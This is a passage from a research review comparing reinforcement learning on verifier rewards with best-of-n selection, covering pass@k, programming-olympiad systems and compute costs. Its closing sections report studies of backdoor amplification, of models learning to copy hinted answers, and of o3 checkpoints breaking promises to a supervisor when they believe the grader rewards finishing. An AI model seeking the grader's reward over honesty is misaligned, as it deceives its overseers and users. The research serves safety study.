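| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | +5.3 points | +0.8 points | about 22 | 14 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 points | −0.1 points | about 21 | 22 |

Both 1.5-billion-parameter models fell behind the models they started from somewhere between 11 and 63 samples. Neither 7-billion-parameter model showed a statistically supported loss, and AceReason stayed ahead at every number of samples up to 128. Where trained models did fall behind, the gap was only about two points.

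### Two problems that started out equal

In Yang's data, ProRL training had opposite effects on two AIME 2024 problems that the starting model had solved equally often. The starting model solved each problem 14 times in 128 attempts. The trained model solved one of them 105 times in 128 and the other not once. When Yang split each set of 128 into halves, the counts were 53 and 52 for the first problem and 0 and 0 for the second, so chance can't explain the difference. These results contradict a common explanation of the crossover, that training improves easy problems and makes hard ones worse.

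The average pass rate can rise while pass@k falls. Training raised the average pass rate on the two problems from 11% to 41%, but at 128 samples the starting model solves both and the trained model solves only one.

Training raised the pass rate on most hard problems. The loss at large k came from the 2% to 3% of problems that the trained model stopped solving, and every crossover disappeared when these were excluded. Chance accounts for some of them, since a problem with a true pass rate of 1 in 128 has a 37% chance of producing no successes in 128 attempts. Chance does not explain all of them, however. In an earlier test of ProRL with a shorter token limit, 13 of the 22 problems that the model had stopped solving remained unsolved after 4,352 attempts each.

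On the lost problems, over 99% of the trained models' replies ended with a properly formatted answer, so the models weren't running out of tokens. More than half of the replies gave the same wrong answer, and in about half the cases this was also the starting model's most common mistake. On one probability problem, the trained model gave the wrong answer 89/125 in 125 of 128 replies. It sometimes wrote out the correction it needed and then dropped it. For nine of these problems, Yang also gave ProRL the opening of a correct solution and let it continue. It almost never reached the right answer from the first 512 tokens, and did so only 17% of the time from the first 4,096.

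To compare training methods, Yang trained several copies of one 1.5-billion-parameter model and tested them on 3,000 new problems, with up to 4,096 samples for the hard ones. Yang trained four of the copies with GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that DeepSeek used for R1. These fell behind the starting model at around 200 samples and solved 10 to 17 fewer problems at 4,096, although that last gap was within the margin of error. A fifth copy, fine-tuned on reference solutions, gained 12 points at one sample, about half the 23 points that one of the GRPO copies gained, but at 4,096 samples it still solved 24 more problems than the starting model. The GRPO copies gave about four different answers per problem, the fine-tuned copy nearly nine and the starting model eighteen.

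### Finishing, reliability and reach

Token limits can also make a gain at one sample misleading. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Shan Yang, 2026) compares 20 released models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters with the models they started from. All of the starting models already wrote long chains of reasoning. The paper divides each change in pass@1 into *finishing* (answering before the tokens run out), *reliability* (being right once finished) and *reach* (solving problems that the starting model can't).

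If f is the share of replies that finish and a is the accuracy of those replies, pass@1 is f × a. Setting reach aside, the change is

$$\Delta(f a) = \underbrace{\Delta f \cdot a_{\text{trained}}}_{\text{finishing}} + \underbrace{f_{\text{start}} \cdot \Delta a}_{\text{reliability}}$$

Suppose the starting model finishes 60% of its replies and gets 80% of those right, for a score of 48%. The trained model finishes 90% and gets 82% of those right, for a score of about 74%. Nearly 25 of the 26 points gained come from finishing more replies and about one from getting more of the finished replies right, so the gain overstates how much the model's reasoning improved.

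At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, whether the models finished their answers accounted for 82% of the changes in score. Shan Yang then checked whether the starting models lacked the ability to solve the problems or just needed more tokens. On problems where the trained models finished more often and scored higher at 4,000 tokens, the trained models scored 68% and the starting models 44%. With 64,000 tokens, the starting models scored 80%. On problems chosen the same way at 8,000 tokens, the starting models rose from 38% to 59%, close to the trained models' 65%.

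The reward explains much of this. An unfinished reply scores zero however good its reasoning is, so a model trained under a short token limit learns to finish within it. A model trained under a long limit can learn to write longer replies, and may then score below its starting model when a test allows fewer tokens. A comparison at one token limit can therefore overstate or understate what training achieved.

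When the starting model had enough tokens to finish, most of the gain came from reliability. Sixteen of the 20 models were trained with token limits that their starting models nearly always finished within. On physics, these 16 gained an average of 3.2 points from reliability and 0.2 from finishing. In a sample of these improved answers, language-model readers found 26 steps that made the difference, all of which also appeared in the starting models' own samples. In 17 cases, the starting model had written the step even in its wrong answers but hadn't carried it through.

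Reach added at most 2.1 points on any of the four sets of problems. The study also examined 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, and only five held up after more sampling or a closer reading. In most of the others, the starting model solved the problem when it had more attempts, or the answers differed only in form.

This is good evidence that new ability is rare in these models, but the study uses a strict definition of reach, which counts a problem only if the starting model finished all eight samples and got every one wrong. Between a tenth and a third of the gain came from problems that the starting model never got right but sometimes didn't finish, and the study counts these under finishing and reliability. If they were counted as unsolved, reach would exceed two points only for ProRL v2, where it would be 6.7.

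### The price theorem

In theory, training need not make any problem harder, because the ideal result of KL-regularized training, the exponential reweighting described earlier, raises the odds of a correct answer on every problem. The losses arise because one set of weights has to serve all the problems. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) proves a theorem about when these losses are unavoidable.

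In Liu's model, a generator has a fixed list of strategies. It picks strategy j with probability w_j, and that strategy solves problem x with probability q_xj. The pass rate on problem x is then

$$p_x = \sum_j w_j \, q_{xj}$$

Training changes only the weights w_j. It multiplies each one by e^(τf_j), where f_j is strategy j's average success over all problems and τ grows with training, and then rescales them to add up to one.

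Training can raise a model's average success rate on a single attempt but reduce the share of problems it solves in many attempts. For example, a generator might try algebra 60% of the time and geometry 40% of the time, on ten problems of which seven can be solved only by algebra and three only by geometry. If the right method always works, a single attempt succeeds 54% of the time on average. If training then raises algebra's share to 99%, the average rises to about 70%, but the pass rate on the geometry problems falls from 40% to 1%. With 16 attempts per problem, the original generator solves almost every problem, and the trained one solves about 74%.

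The example meets both of the theorem's assumptions. The first, *exclusive specialization*, is that each strategy is the only way to solve some problems. Because probabilities add up to one, using one strategy more means using another less, which makes the problems that only the other can solve harder. Every increase in pass@1 therefore lowers the pass rate on at least one problem. The second, *fine coverage*, is that only strategies with below-average success can solve the hardest problems. Training then makes those problems even harder, and the starting model must overtake the trained one at some k.

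Liu also gives an exact condition for when a gain on some problems requires a loss on others. It must be possible to give each problem a positive weight so that every strategy has the same weighted total. In the example, a weight of 3 for each algebra problem and 7 for each geometry problem gives both strategies a total of 21. Shifting between them can't change that total, so any gain on one group means a loss on the other.

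The condition fails if a good generalist strategy is available. Suppose one specialist strategy solves three problems with probabilities of 100%, 90% and 50%, another solves them with probabilities of 90%, 100% and 50%, and a generalist solves them with probabilities of 96%, 96% and 100%. Each strategy is the best at one problem. But a generator that uses the first specialist 60% of the time and the second 40% of the time can switch entirely to the generalist without getting worse at any problem.

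Liu's theorem assumes that a model's strategies are fixed and that training only changes how often the generator uses each one. Liu presents the theorem as settling the dispute and says that reinforcement learning can't widen the range of problems a model can solve. That goes too far, because the conclusion is built into the assumption. The theorem doesn't apply if training makes the generator better at carrying out a strategy or lets it combine two strategies into a third, and many of the reliability gains in Shan Yang's study look like better execution. The theorem is a plausible explanation of why some models lose the ability to solve some problems, but it doesn't prove that every model must.

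### Longer training and new combinations of skills

The best-known evidence that training adds new ability comes from ProRL (2025), which trained a small model for thousands of updates on varied tasks. ProRL reported that prolonged training expanded the set of problems the model could solve, and suggested that earlier runs had been too short.

Independent tests support this only in part. In Chen Yang's comparison, which covered only mathematics, ProRL-1.5B stopped solving about three times as many problems as it newly solved. Shan Yang found that ProRL v2's entire gain on physics at its own limit of 8,000 tokens came from finishing its answers more often. But ProRL v2 also solved two of the five physics problems that still counted as newly solved after checking. Across the models in that study, the length of training didn't predict the range of problems a model could solve.

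Longer training also stops helping at some point. According to *BroRL* (2025), ProRL levelled off after about 3,000 updates, and continuing with the same method moved its average mathematics score only from 61.69 to 62.08, then to 62.02. Drawing 512 samples per problem instead of 16 gave further gains for a similar total number of samples. The programming score rose by 1.48 points, compared with 0.74 for the original method. Larger groups of samples are more likely to include a rare success that the model can learn from. At a pass rate of 0.5%, the chance of at least one success is 8% in a group of 16 and 92% in a group of 512.

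Controlled experiments give stronger evidence that training adds new ability, because the researchers know what the model could do beforehand. In a study by Yuan and colleagues, described in *Primitives and Paths* (2026), a model learned functions such as f and g separately but never saw the combination f(g(x)). Reinforcement learning then helped it learn the combination. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) reports a similar result for Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target. The researchers removed one arithmetic pattern from the training problems. The starting model could write the pattern but hardly ever used it on the right puzzles, even when sampled very many times, while the trained model learned to do so.

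Whether a trained model still outperforms its starting model when both get many samples per problem seems to depend on what the starting model already knows. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) tested models with up to 512 samples per problem. Models that had learned the component skills through fine-tuning before reinforcement learning outperformed their starting points even with large numbers of samples. When models had instead memorized the combined task without the components, the starting model caught up by 32 samples. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) found that a starting model practically never solved the hardest test problems, even with 1,024 samples, while the trained model solved them reliably with 16.

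These tasks are artificial, but two studies found some new ability on ordinary benchmarks too. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but as training continued, losses on other problems increasingly offset these gains. That would explain how pass@256 can stay flat or fall while the model learns to solve new problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) found that ordinary RLVR slightly lowered pass@256 on average, but that a curriculum that took account of what the model could already solve let it solve some problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts.

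Popular benchmarks may be too easy to reveal such gains. *MATH-Beyond* (2025) reports that many small open models already solve nearly all of MATH-500 and AIME 2024 with 1,024 samples per problem, which leaves a trained model almost nothing new to solve. The paper introduces a benchmark of problems that these models fail to solve even with that many samples.

The evidence suggests that ordinary RLVR mostly makes models more reliable at producing solutions they could already find. Models can also gain new abilities, but this seems to require the right skills, problems and amount of exploration. The largest models in these comparisons have 32 billion parameters, so the balance between reliability and new ability could be different for leading commercial models, which are trained at a much larger scale.

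### What selection would have to pay

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines *efficiency improvement* as solving a problem more reliably than the starting model did, and *capability expansion* as solving one that the starting model couldn't solve with any number of samples. The second definition is too strict for a cost comparison, because a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability and would eventually produce almost any solution given enough samples. A developer only needs to know whether they can afford the number of samples the starting model needs.

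ProRL raised the pass rate on the AIME problem from 11% to 82%. Sampling 15 answers from the starting model and selecting one with a reliable verifier also reaches 82%. At the prices in the earlier example, a company whose queries were all like this one would recover the cost of a $50,000 training run after about 160,000 queries.

Most sets of problems include some that need many more samples than others. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before training and right afterwards. With repeated sampling, the starting model's results on these problems were:

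| Samples | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved at least once | 24% | 60% | 78% | 91% | 97% | 100% |

Sixteen samples recover 91% of the gain from training, and recovering the rest takes 64. A developer who can accept 91% should therefore calculate the break-even volume for 16 samples. Some gains require neither training nor selection. In the same study, much of the early improvement came from putting answers in the required format, and a more lenient answer checker could have accepted them without it. Allowing longer replies can also achieve the gains that come from finishing within the length limit, though a model that finishes sooner saves tokens on every query.

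Yue and colleagues' starting model solved 69% of problems within 256 attempts, but a user needs a verifier to pick out the correct answers. The trained model solved 28% on the first attempt, which a user can benefit from even without a verifier.

This kind of calculation doesn't apply to problems that a model gains or loses the ability to solve through training. If the starting model fails a problem 1,024 times in a row, selection may need thousands of samples or never succeed. The starting model needs about nine attempts on average to solve the AIME problem that ProRL lost, and more attempts from the trained model probably won't help. A developer with a good verifier could keep both models, try the trained one first and use the starting model when the verifier rejects the trained model's answers. On Chen Yang's 1,060 problems, with 128 attempts from each model, DeepScaleR and its starting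 model would together solve about 12 more problems than the starting model alone and 33 more than DeepScaleR alone.

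## What developers have done in deployed systems

Programming contests are the best-documented case of developers combining selection and training. The contest's official grader serves as the verifier, and several developers have published how their systems get from a problem to a submitted answer. Over a few years, as developers relied more on training, these systems went from generating up to a million programs per problem to generating a thousand or two, though even the strongest still choose among many candidates.

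### From a million programs to ten thousand

DeepMind's AlphaCode and its successor, AlphaCode 2, generated many programs for each problem and selected a few to submit. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that both systems generated up to a million programs per problem and used a hand-designed procedure to choose ten. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, give the same figure for AlphaCode 2 but about 100,000 for AlphaCode. AlphaCode finished near the middle of the field on Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests, and AlphaCode 2 beat 85% of contestants.

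OpenAI used more training and fewer samples for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for secondary-school students. It continued the reinforcement learning of its reasoning model o1 on hard programming problems and called the result o1-ioi. The olympiad has six problems, each worth 100 points and divided into subtasks. Contestants can submit up to 50 programs per problem and keep their best score on each subtask.

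The system sampled 10,000 programs for each subtask and then had to choose which to submit. The official tests were hidden, so the model wrote programs to generate random test inputs and validators to check whether an input obeyed the subtask's rules. The system kept an input if at least 75% of the validators accepted it. It then ran the candidate programs on these inputs and grouped those with identical outputs into clusters. The correct outputs were unknown, so programs in the same cluster agreed with each other but were not necessarily correct.

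The system then ranked the clusters using each program's learned score, its errors on the invented inputs and its results on the few public tests. It submitted the best program from the best cluster, starting with the hardest subtasks, and penalized a cluster after each attempt. OpenAI had tuned the penalties on problems from earlier olympiads.

Simulated Codeforces contests show roughly how much each part contributed. The original o1 was rated 1673. The extra training raised the rating to 1807, discarding programs that failed the public tests raised it to 2092, and the full selection procedure raised it to 2214, better than 98% of contestants. The extra training therefore added 134 points and selection added 407, of which 285 came from the public tests alone.

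At the olympiad itself, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, about the middle of the field. Fifty programs chosen at random would have averaged 156. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection procedure, the score would have been 362, just enough for a gold medal. The model had therefore written programs good enough for gold, but the selection procedure did not select all of them. It closed only a little over a quarter of the gap between the score from random choice and the score from 10,000 submissions.

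### What o3's higher score leaves open

OpenAI later ran a newer model, o3, on the same six problems without the clustering and ranking. It gave the model each whole problem in a single prompt, generated 1,024 programs for each problem, and submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation to produce. They scored 395.64, above the gold threshold of about 360. OpenAI concluded that large-scale reinforcement learning alone can reach this level.

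The comparison can't separate the effect of training from that of selection. o3 had more reinforcement learning than o1-ioi and far more training compute than o1, and the version that attempted the olympiad problems also had newer training data. Any of these could account for part of the 183-point difference. Separating the two effects would require o3's score with 50 randomly chosen programs, to compare with o1-ioi's 156 points.

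OpenAI also used selection with o3. It chose 50 programs from 1,024, and the grader then kept the best result on each subtask. That second step is selection with a perfect verifier, and it would have helped even if OpenAI had chosen the 50 at random.

Some of the checking also moved into the model's reply. OpenAI describes o3 writing a slow but simple program for a problem, running it alongside its fast program on small inputs, and comparing the outputs before answering. OpenAI reports that o3 learned to do this during reinforcement learning. The clustering in o1-ioi similarly compared programs with one another without knowing the right answer. Checking within a reply still uses tokens, so o3 did not necessarily use a tenth of the compute even though it drew about a tenth as many samples.

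OpenAI says it dropped the pipeline because o1-ioi's success depended on people designing it, and the company wanted to see what the model could develop on its own. The paper doesn't give cost as a motive. It also reports results on HackerRank Astra, a set of 65 software projects without public tests, where a hand-built pipeline would have had little to check solutions against. o1 solved 63.9% of the tasks on the first attempt, about three percentage points more than an earlier version with less reinforcement learning.

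### Heavier selection from an open model

Samadi and colleagues at the chipmaker NVIDIA took the opposite approach, leaving OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b unchanged and working on how to select its outputs. Their method, GenCluster, generated 5,000 programs for each subtask of the 2025 olympiad. Each problem had between 2 and 12 subtasks, and therefore 10,000 to 60,000 programs.

GenCluster groups programs by their outputs, as o1-ioi did, and then holds a tournament. The program with the longest reasoning represents its cluster, and each cluster plays ten matches against randomly chosen opponents. The language model reads both programs and picks the better one, and clusters with more wins get submitted first. With the same 5,000 candidates per subtask and the same limit of 50 submissions per problem, different selection rules gave very different scores:

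| Selection rule | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|
| Longest reasoning | 277 |
| Largest clusters first | 300 |
| Random | 300 |
| Majority vote on outputs | 314 |
| GenCluster, random program represents each cluster | 406 |
| GenCluster | 447 |

Choosing the largest clusters was no better than chance. On hard subtasks, only a small fraction of the programs are correct, so agreement among many programs is poor evidence that they are right. The model's own judgments were far more useful, and the full method scored 147 points more than random choice.

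The first row is also relevant to o3, because OpenAI chose o3's programs in roughly the same way, by length of reasoning. With gpt-oss-120b, this rule did slightly worse than random choice. If the same was true of o3, the choice of 50 programs contributed even less to its score than it appears to, and training and the official grader contributed more. But the two models may differ, and within GenCluster, using the program with the longest reasoning to represent each cluster did help.

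GenCluster's score kept rising as it generated more candidate programs, but raising it from 332 to 447 took a hundredfold increase, from 50 to 5,000 per subtask. The higher score was just above the 438.3 required for gold. GenCluster also depends on a suitable generator. Of the four open models that Samadi and colleagues tried, only gpt-oss-120b could have reached gold with 5,000 programs per subtask, even with unlimited submissions.

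Samadi and colleagues wanted a gold-medal result that others could reproduce. OpenAI had announced a gold-medal score at the same olympiad, high enough for sixth place among the human contestants, but they say it had not disclosed its method or compute. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell how much of OpenAI's result came from training and how much from selection.

### Training and selection in one system

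An NVIDIA team with some of the same members then combined the two approaches. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, September 2026) describes two models trained for programming contests. The smaller, Nano-CC, has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion of them for each token.

The team first fine-tuned the model on 1.2 million worked solutions by a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With one program per problem, this raised its average score at the 2025 olympiad from 130 to 280. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 291. The chosen version had gone through only 39 reinforcement learning updates of 1,024 programs each, about 40,000 programs in total, although a single program and its reasoning could run to 255,000 tokens.

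The team also measured what each version could do with 200 programs per problem if the grader scored them all and kept the best result on each subtask:

| | One program | Best of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 130 | 272 |
| Trained model (Nano-CC) | 291 | 461 |

Using a perfect verifier to select from 200 of the original model's programs gave a lower score than taking a single program from the trained model. So n in the break-even formula is above 200 here, which strongly favors training for anyone with many such problems. Training also added more points with selection (189) than without it (161).

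Nearly all of that gain came from copying a stronger model. When the team applied reinforcement learning directly to the original model, the score rose only to about 149 after 30 updates, far below the 272 the original model reached with 200 samples. Yue and colleagues found a similar contrast between reinforcement learning and learning from a stronger model.

At the contest, the team used a search method called GenCorrect. In each of five rounds, the model wrote up to 200 programs for a problem, and the system grouped similar ones and submitted ten. The grader returned a score for each subtask, and the next round's prompt included these results and three earlier programs to improve on. Fine-tuning had prepared Nano-CC for this kind of search, because some of the training examples showed the stronger model improving an earlier program. Nano-CC's score rose from 361 after the first round to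 468 after the fifth, well above the gold threshold.

The larger model, Ultra-CC, has 550 billion parameters. It led Nano-CC by about 13 points with a single program per problem, fell behind after one round of GenCorrect, and led by 34 after five rounds, with 502 points. A developer who chose a generator by its score on one attempt would have underestimated how much the larger model gains from search.

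Ficek and colleagues did not train Ultra-CC with reinforcement learning on contest problems. They say that doing so at that scale would have exceeded their compute budget and that fine-tuning had provided most of the gains anyway. However, they started from a checkpoint that had already been through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

For the 2026 olympiad, the team fine-tuned Ultra-CC on solutions from a different model, GLM-5.2, and ran it unofficially during the contest under the same time and submission limits as the contestants. It scored 535.4, ahead of the best human score of 498.27. The system generated 200 programs per problem in each of the first four rounds and 1,000 in the last. To finish in time, the team stored the model's weights at lower precision, which made generation 3.7 times as fast but cut the score for a single program from 59.4% to 52.8% on the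 previous year's problems.

The run used up to 760 GPUs over two five-hour sessions, or at most 7,600 GPU-hours for six problems. The larger final round may not have been necessary. Five later runs with the standard procedure averaged 521.7 and ranged from 495 to 545.8.

The published olympiad results now span three years:

| System | Olympiad | Candidates | Score | Gold threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
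| o1-ioi | 2024 | 10,000 per subtask | 213 | about 360 |
| o3 | 2024 | 1,024 per problem | 396 | about 360 |
| gpt-oss-120b with GenCluster | 2025 | 5,000 per subtask | 447 | 438 |
| Nano-CC with GenCorrect | 2025 | up to 1,000 per problem | 468 | 438 |
| Ultra-CC with GenCorrect | 2025 | up to 1,000 per problem | 502 | 438 |
| Ultra-CC, contest version | 2026 | up to 1,800 per problem | 535 | 361 |

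The decline in selection is smaller when measured in tokens than in candidates. The contest version of Ultra-CC averaged about 84,000 tokens per attempt on the 2025 problems, so 1,800 attempts would take about 150 million tokens. If AlphaCode 2's programs averaged 500 tokens, which is a guess, a million of them would have taken 500 million. On that assumption, the number of candidates fell by a factor of more than 500, while the number of tokens fell by a factor of about three.

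### What companies spend on research and on serving

A contest team can spend over a thousand GPU-hours on one problem, but a service with millions of users can't. How much commercial services spend on selection is hard to find out, because company accounts at best separate research from serving. A company that draws sixteen replies and shows the user one would record all sixteen as serving costs. Epoch AI compiled the following figures for 2025:

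| Company | Period | Research compute | Serving compute | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | full year | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 1.5 |
| MiniMax | first nine months | $142 million | $38 million | 3.7 |
| Z.ai | first half | $183 million | $9 million | 20 |

The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, come from documents they published when they listed their shares. The Anthropic figures, which Epoch AI considers somewhat speculative, are based on press reports.

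OpenAI's audited accounts have leaked. Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* reports that in 2024 research and development cost $7.81 billion and the cost of revenue, which includes serving, was $2.65 billion. According to TechSpot, these rose to $19.18 billion and $7.5 billion in 2025. Research spending includes much besides compute, so OpenAI's payments to Microsoft may be a better guide to its compute spending. Cape Fear Advisors' *OpenAI, adding it up* reports that OpenAI booked $10.59 billion of these payments as research and $6.05 billion as cost of revenue, a ratio of about 1.75. The research firm Sacra estimates that inference alone cost $8.4 billion in 2025. This exceeds the entire audited cost of revenue, so either Sacra defines inference more broadly or one of the figures is wrong.

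The research column includes much more than training the models that users get. Epoch AI found that final training runs were a small share of research compute at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. Experiments take up much of the rest. Reinforcement learning also generates many outputs, so some of what companies call training is sampling and scoring. None of these figures shows how much compute goes into training on a verifier's scores.

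Spending on compute is growing very quickly. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The Decoder reported that OpenAI expected to spend $665 billion on training and running models by 2030, with nearly $440 billion of that for training. OpenAI has since raised its planned spending, and Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, describes how the expected compute bill grew between February and July.

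The cost of extra samples depends on whether a company has spare computing capacity. According to Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, Anthropic typically contracts for capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so its near-term costs are largely fixed. If some of that capacity is idle at night, running best-of-16 on an overnight job costs almost nothing extra. When capacity is full, the same sixteen samples displace paying customers' requests or force the company to buy more capacity. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term compute at prices well above those in its long-term contracts.

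Outsiders can't apply the break-even formula to Anthropic because, as Strauss and O'Reilly note, its IPO filing omits token volumes, revenue per token, cost per token, and the share of contracted capacity in use. They want regulators to require these figures from AI developers, much as oil producers have to report output and cost per barrel. Even with these figures, outsiders couldn't separate selection from ordinary serving unless companies also reported how many of the tokens they generated reached a user.

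### Capacity, demand and the pressure to economize

In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold, so additional chips explain only part of the growth. If demand stayed the same, a developer whose capacity grew 4.6-fold could generate more than four times as many samples for every task.

But Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?*, from May 2026, estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold per year, while the world's inference capacity was growing 3.4-fold. If both rates held, demand would nearly triple relative to supply each year. The estimates are very uncertain. Epoch AI put the capacity of the newest NVIDIA chips at between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens per second, depending on request length, and possible demand at between 200 million and 4 billion. The ranges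 overlap too much to show whether there was already a shortage. However, Anthropic had started to reduce quotas at peak hours and encourage use at other times.

When capacity is short, every discarded sample takes up capacity that could have served someone else, and prices per token may not reflect this cost to selection. Developers can also economize by making inference cheaper. Hess (2026), in *OpenAI engineers claim to discover way to cut inference costs in half*, reported such an advance at a time when business customers were facing enormous bills. Halving the cost of generation would help selection more than training. In the earlier example of a coding assistant that uses best-of-16, it would raise the break-even volume from 150,000 to about 220,000 queries, even after allowing for cheaper samples during training.

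It is therefore reasonable to infer that serving costs push developers towards models that succeed on the first attempt. However, OpenAI said it moved from o1-ioi to o3 to avoid hand-built strategies, though it may also have cared about cost. NVIDIA's team, the only contest developers to explain a choice by its cost, skipped reinforcement learning for the large model because of the expense and put its compute into fine-tuning and more samples. That choice makes sense for six problems, but it is weak evidence about what a company would do for a hundred million queries a day.

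### Outputs as training data

Developers can train their own models on the outputs that a verifier selects, as DeepSeek did with R1 and Google DeepMind did with Gemma. For its general-purpose Ultra model, NVIDIA instead trained a separate version using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), then used that version as a teacher. The general model learned reasoning skills from the teacher's outputs.

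People outside the company can do the same. Suppose the company with the coding assistant leaves its generator unchanged and runs best-of-16 for every customer, so that each program it returns has passed the tests. A customer who saves 50,000 of these programs has much the same dataset that the company would have built for rejection-sampling fine-tuning, without having to run the verifier or discard any failures. At the example's prices, those programs cost the company $17,600 to produce. If the customer fine-tunes a model on them, that model learns to write programs that the company's tests accept, even though the company chose not to train its own model.

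A developer can improve its model substantially by training it on the outputs of another developer's model. NVIDIA fine-tuned Nano-CC, one of its contest models, on solutions from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. This closed about three quarters of the gap between Nano-CC's original score at the 2025 olympiad and its teacher's. On LiveCodeBench Pro, another set of contest problems, Nano-CC rose from 17.6% to 70.7%, slightly above the teacher's 69.5%. DeepSeek built the teacher but had no other part in this training.

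The choice of teacher mattered for the larger model too. On the 2025 problems, GLM-5.2 scored 66.0% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 55.3%, and GLM-5.2 used about 30% fewer tokens. The version of Ultra-CC trained on GLM-5.2 scored 59.4%, against 50.7% for the one trained on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and its replies were somewhat shorter, so a student can pick up its teacher's way of working as well as its knowledge.

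These conditions favored copying because both teachers are open models and the team could collect their full reasoning. A service that shows only the finished program gives a rival less to learn from, but it still provides examples that have passed its verifier. A rival with its own tests can discard any that are wrong and use the rest as a starting point for reinforcement learning. A developer that sells selected outputs can therefore decide whether to train its own generator on them, but has much less control over whether others do the same.

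## How training on a verifier's reward changes a model's behaviour

Best-of-n can return a bad output, but it doesn't change the model, which behaves exactly as before once the verifier is removed or the user asks about something else. Training updates weights that the model uses for every task, so an update that makes one kind of program more likely can also change how the model answers a medical question or describes its own goals.

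On tasks where the verifier isn't running, a developer who chose selection would be using the starting model. Many experiments that compare a model before and after training therefore also compare selection with training on those tasks. Researchers have examined successive stages of training runs for changes other than those in the score and the lost ability to solve some hard problems, and several have found them.

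### Traits that rise with the reward

Training reinforces whole outputs, and an output that passes has many properties besides passing. Any property that is more common among reinforced outputs than among the rest will spread, whether or not the developer wanted it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let s be a score for some trait of an output, and let ω be the factor by which an update changes the output's probability. The average level of the trait, T, then changes by

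$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

Suppose 30% of a model's replies agree with a hint in the prompt, and an update makes those replies 1.2 times as likely. The covariance is 0.06, so the share of replies that agree with the hint rises by 0.06, from 30% to 36%. The full equation has a second term for traits whose score can change while the output stays the same, such as patterns in the model's internal activity. That term is zero for any trait a reader can judge from the text alone.

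Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, using multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included an answer that "another person" had suggested. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The share of suggestions that were right varied between runs, from 10% to 90%. Each run made 100 updates, each on 128 replies. After training, they gave the model 512 questions with two different wrong suggestions and measured how often its answer followed the suggestion.

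Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong suggestion. The equation's predictions, added up over the run, closely matched the measured change. Copying spread because, on a question with four options, a model that can't do the arithmetic is right 25% of the time if it guesses and 50% of the time if it copies suggestions that are right half the time. Stronger models would gain less from copying, so the effect may not be as large for them.

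Selection also changes the probabilities of outputs, so the same equation applies to the outputs that best-of-n selects. If suggestions are usually right, copied answers will be more common among the selected outputs than among the candidates. But when a suggestion is wrong, selection uses the answer key to filter out the copied answer. The trained model has learned to copy and has to answer without the key, so it may give the wrong answer.

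Reinforcement learning can strengthen a trait that didn't come from the training problems. Zhang (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, found that training with an ordinary, unmodified reward can amplify a hidden behavior that someone planted in the model earlier.

### Siding with the grader

Training on almost any reward could increase *reward-seeking*, which *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines as the degree to which a model's behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards. A model that works out what its grader rewards, and then does it, will score well on nearly every task. The grader is any automatic process that scores the output, such as a verifier.

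Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and one trying to do what its developer intended behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior. Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI therefore needed to change what the model believed about the grader. When a prompt simply states the grader's preference, models often recognize it as a test. GPT-5.5, for example, treated a conflict between the grader and users as a trap and wrote the code that users were supposed to prefer.

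Instead, they fine-tuned two copies of each model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then did a coding task in which they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The researchers used an early and a late checkpoint (a saved version of the model) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The copies broke the promise at these rates:

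| Checkpoint | Grader said to reward finishing | Grader said to reward honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

After the late checkpoint learned from the documents that the grader wanted the task finished, it broke the promise about as often as before. When it learned instead that the grader wanted honesty, it almost stopped breaking the promise. It often stated the choice explicitly in its written reasoning.

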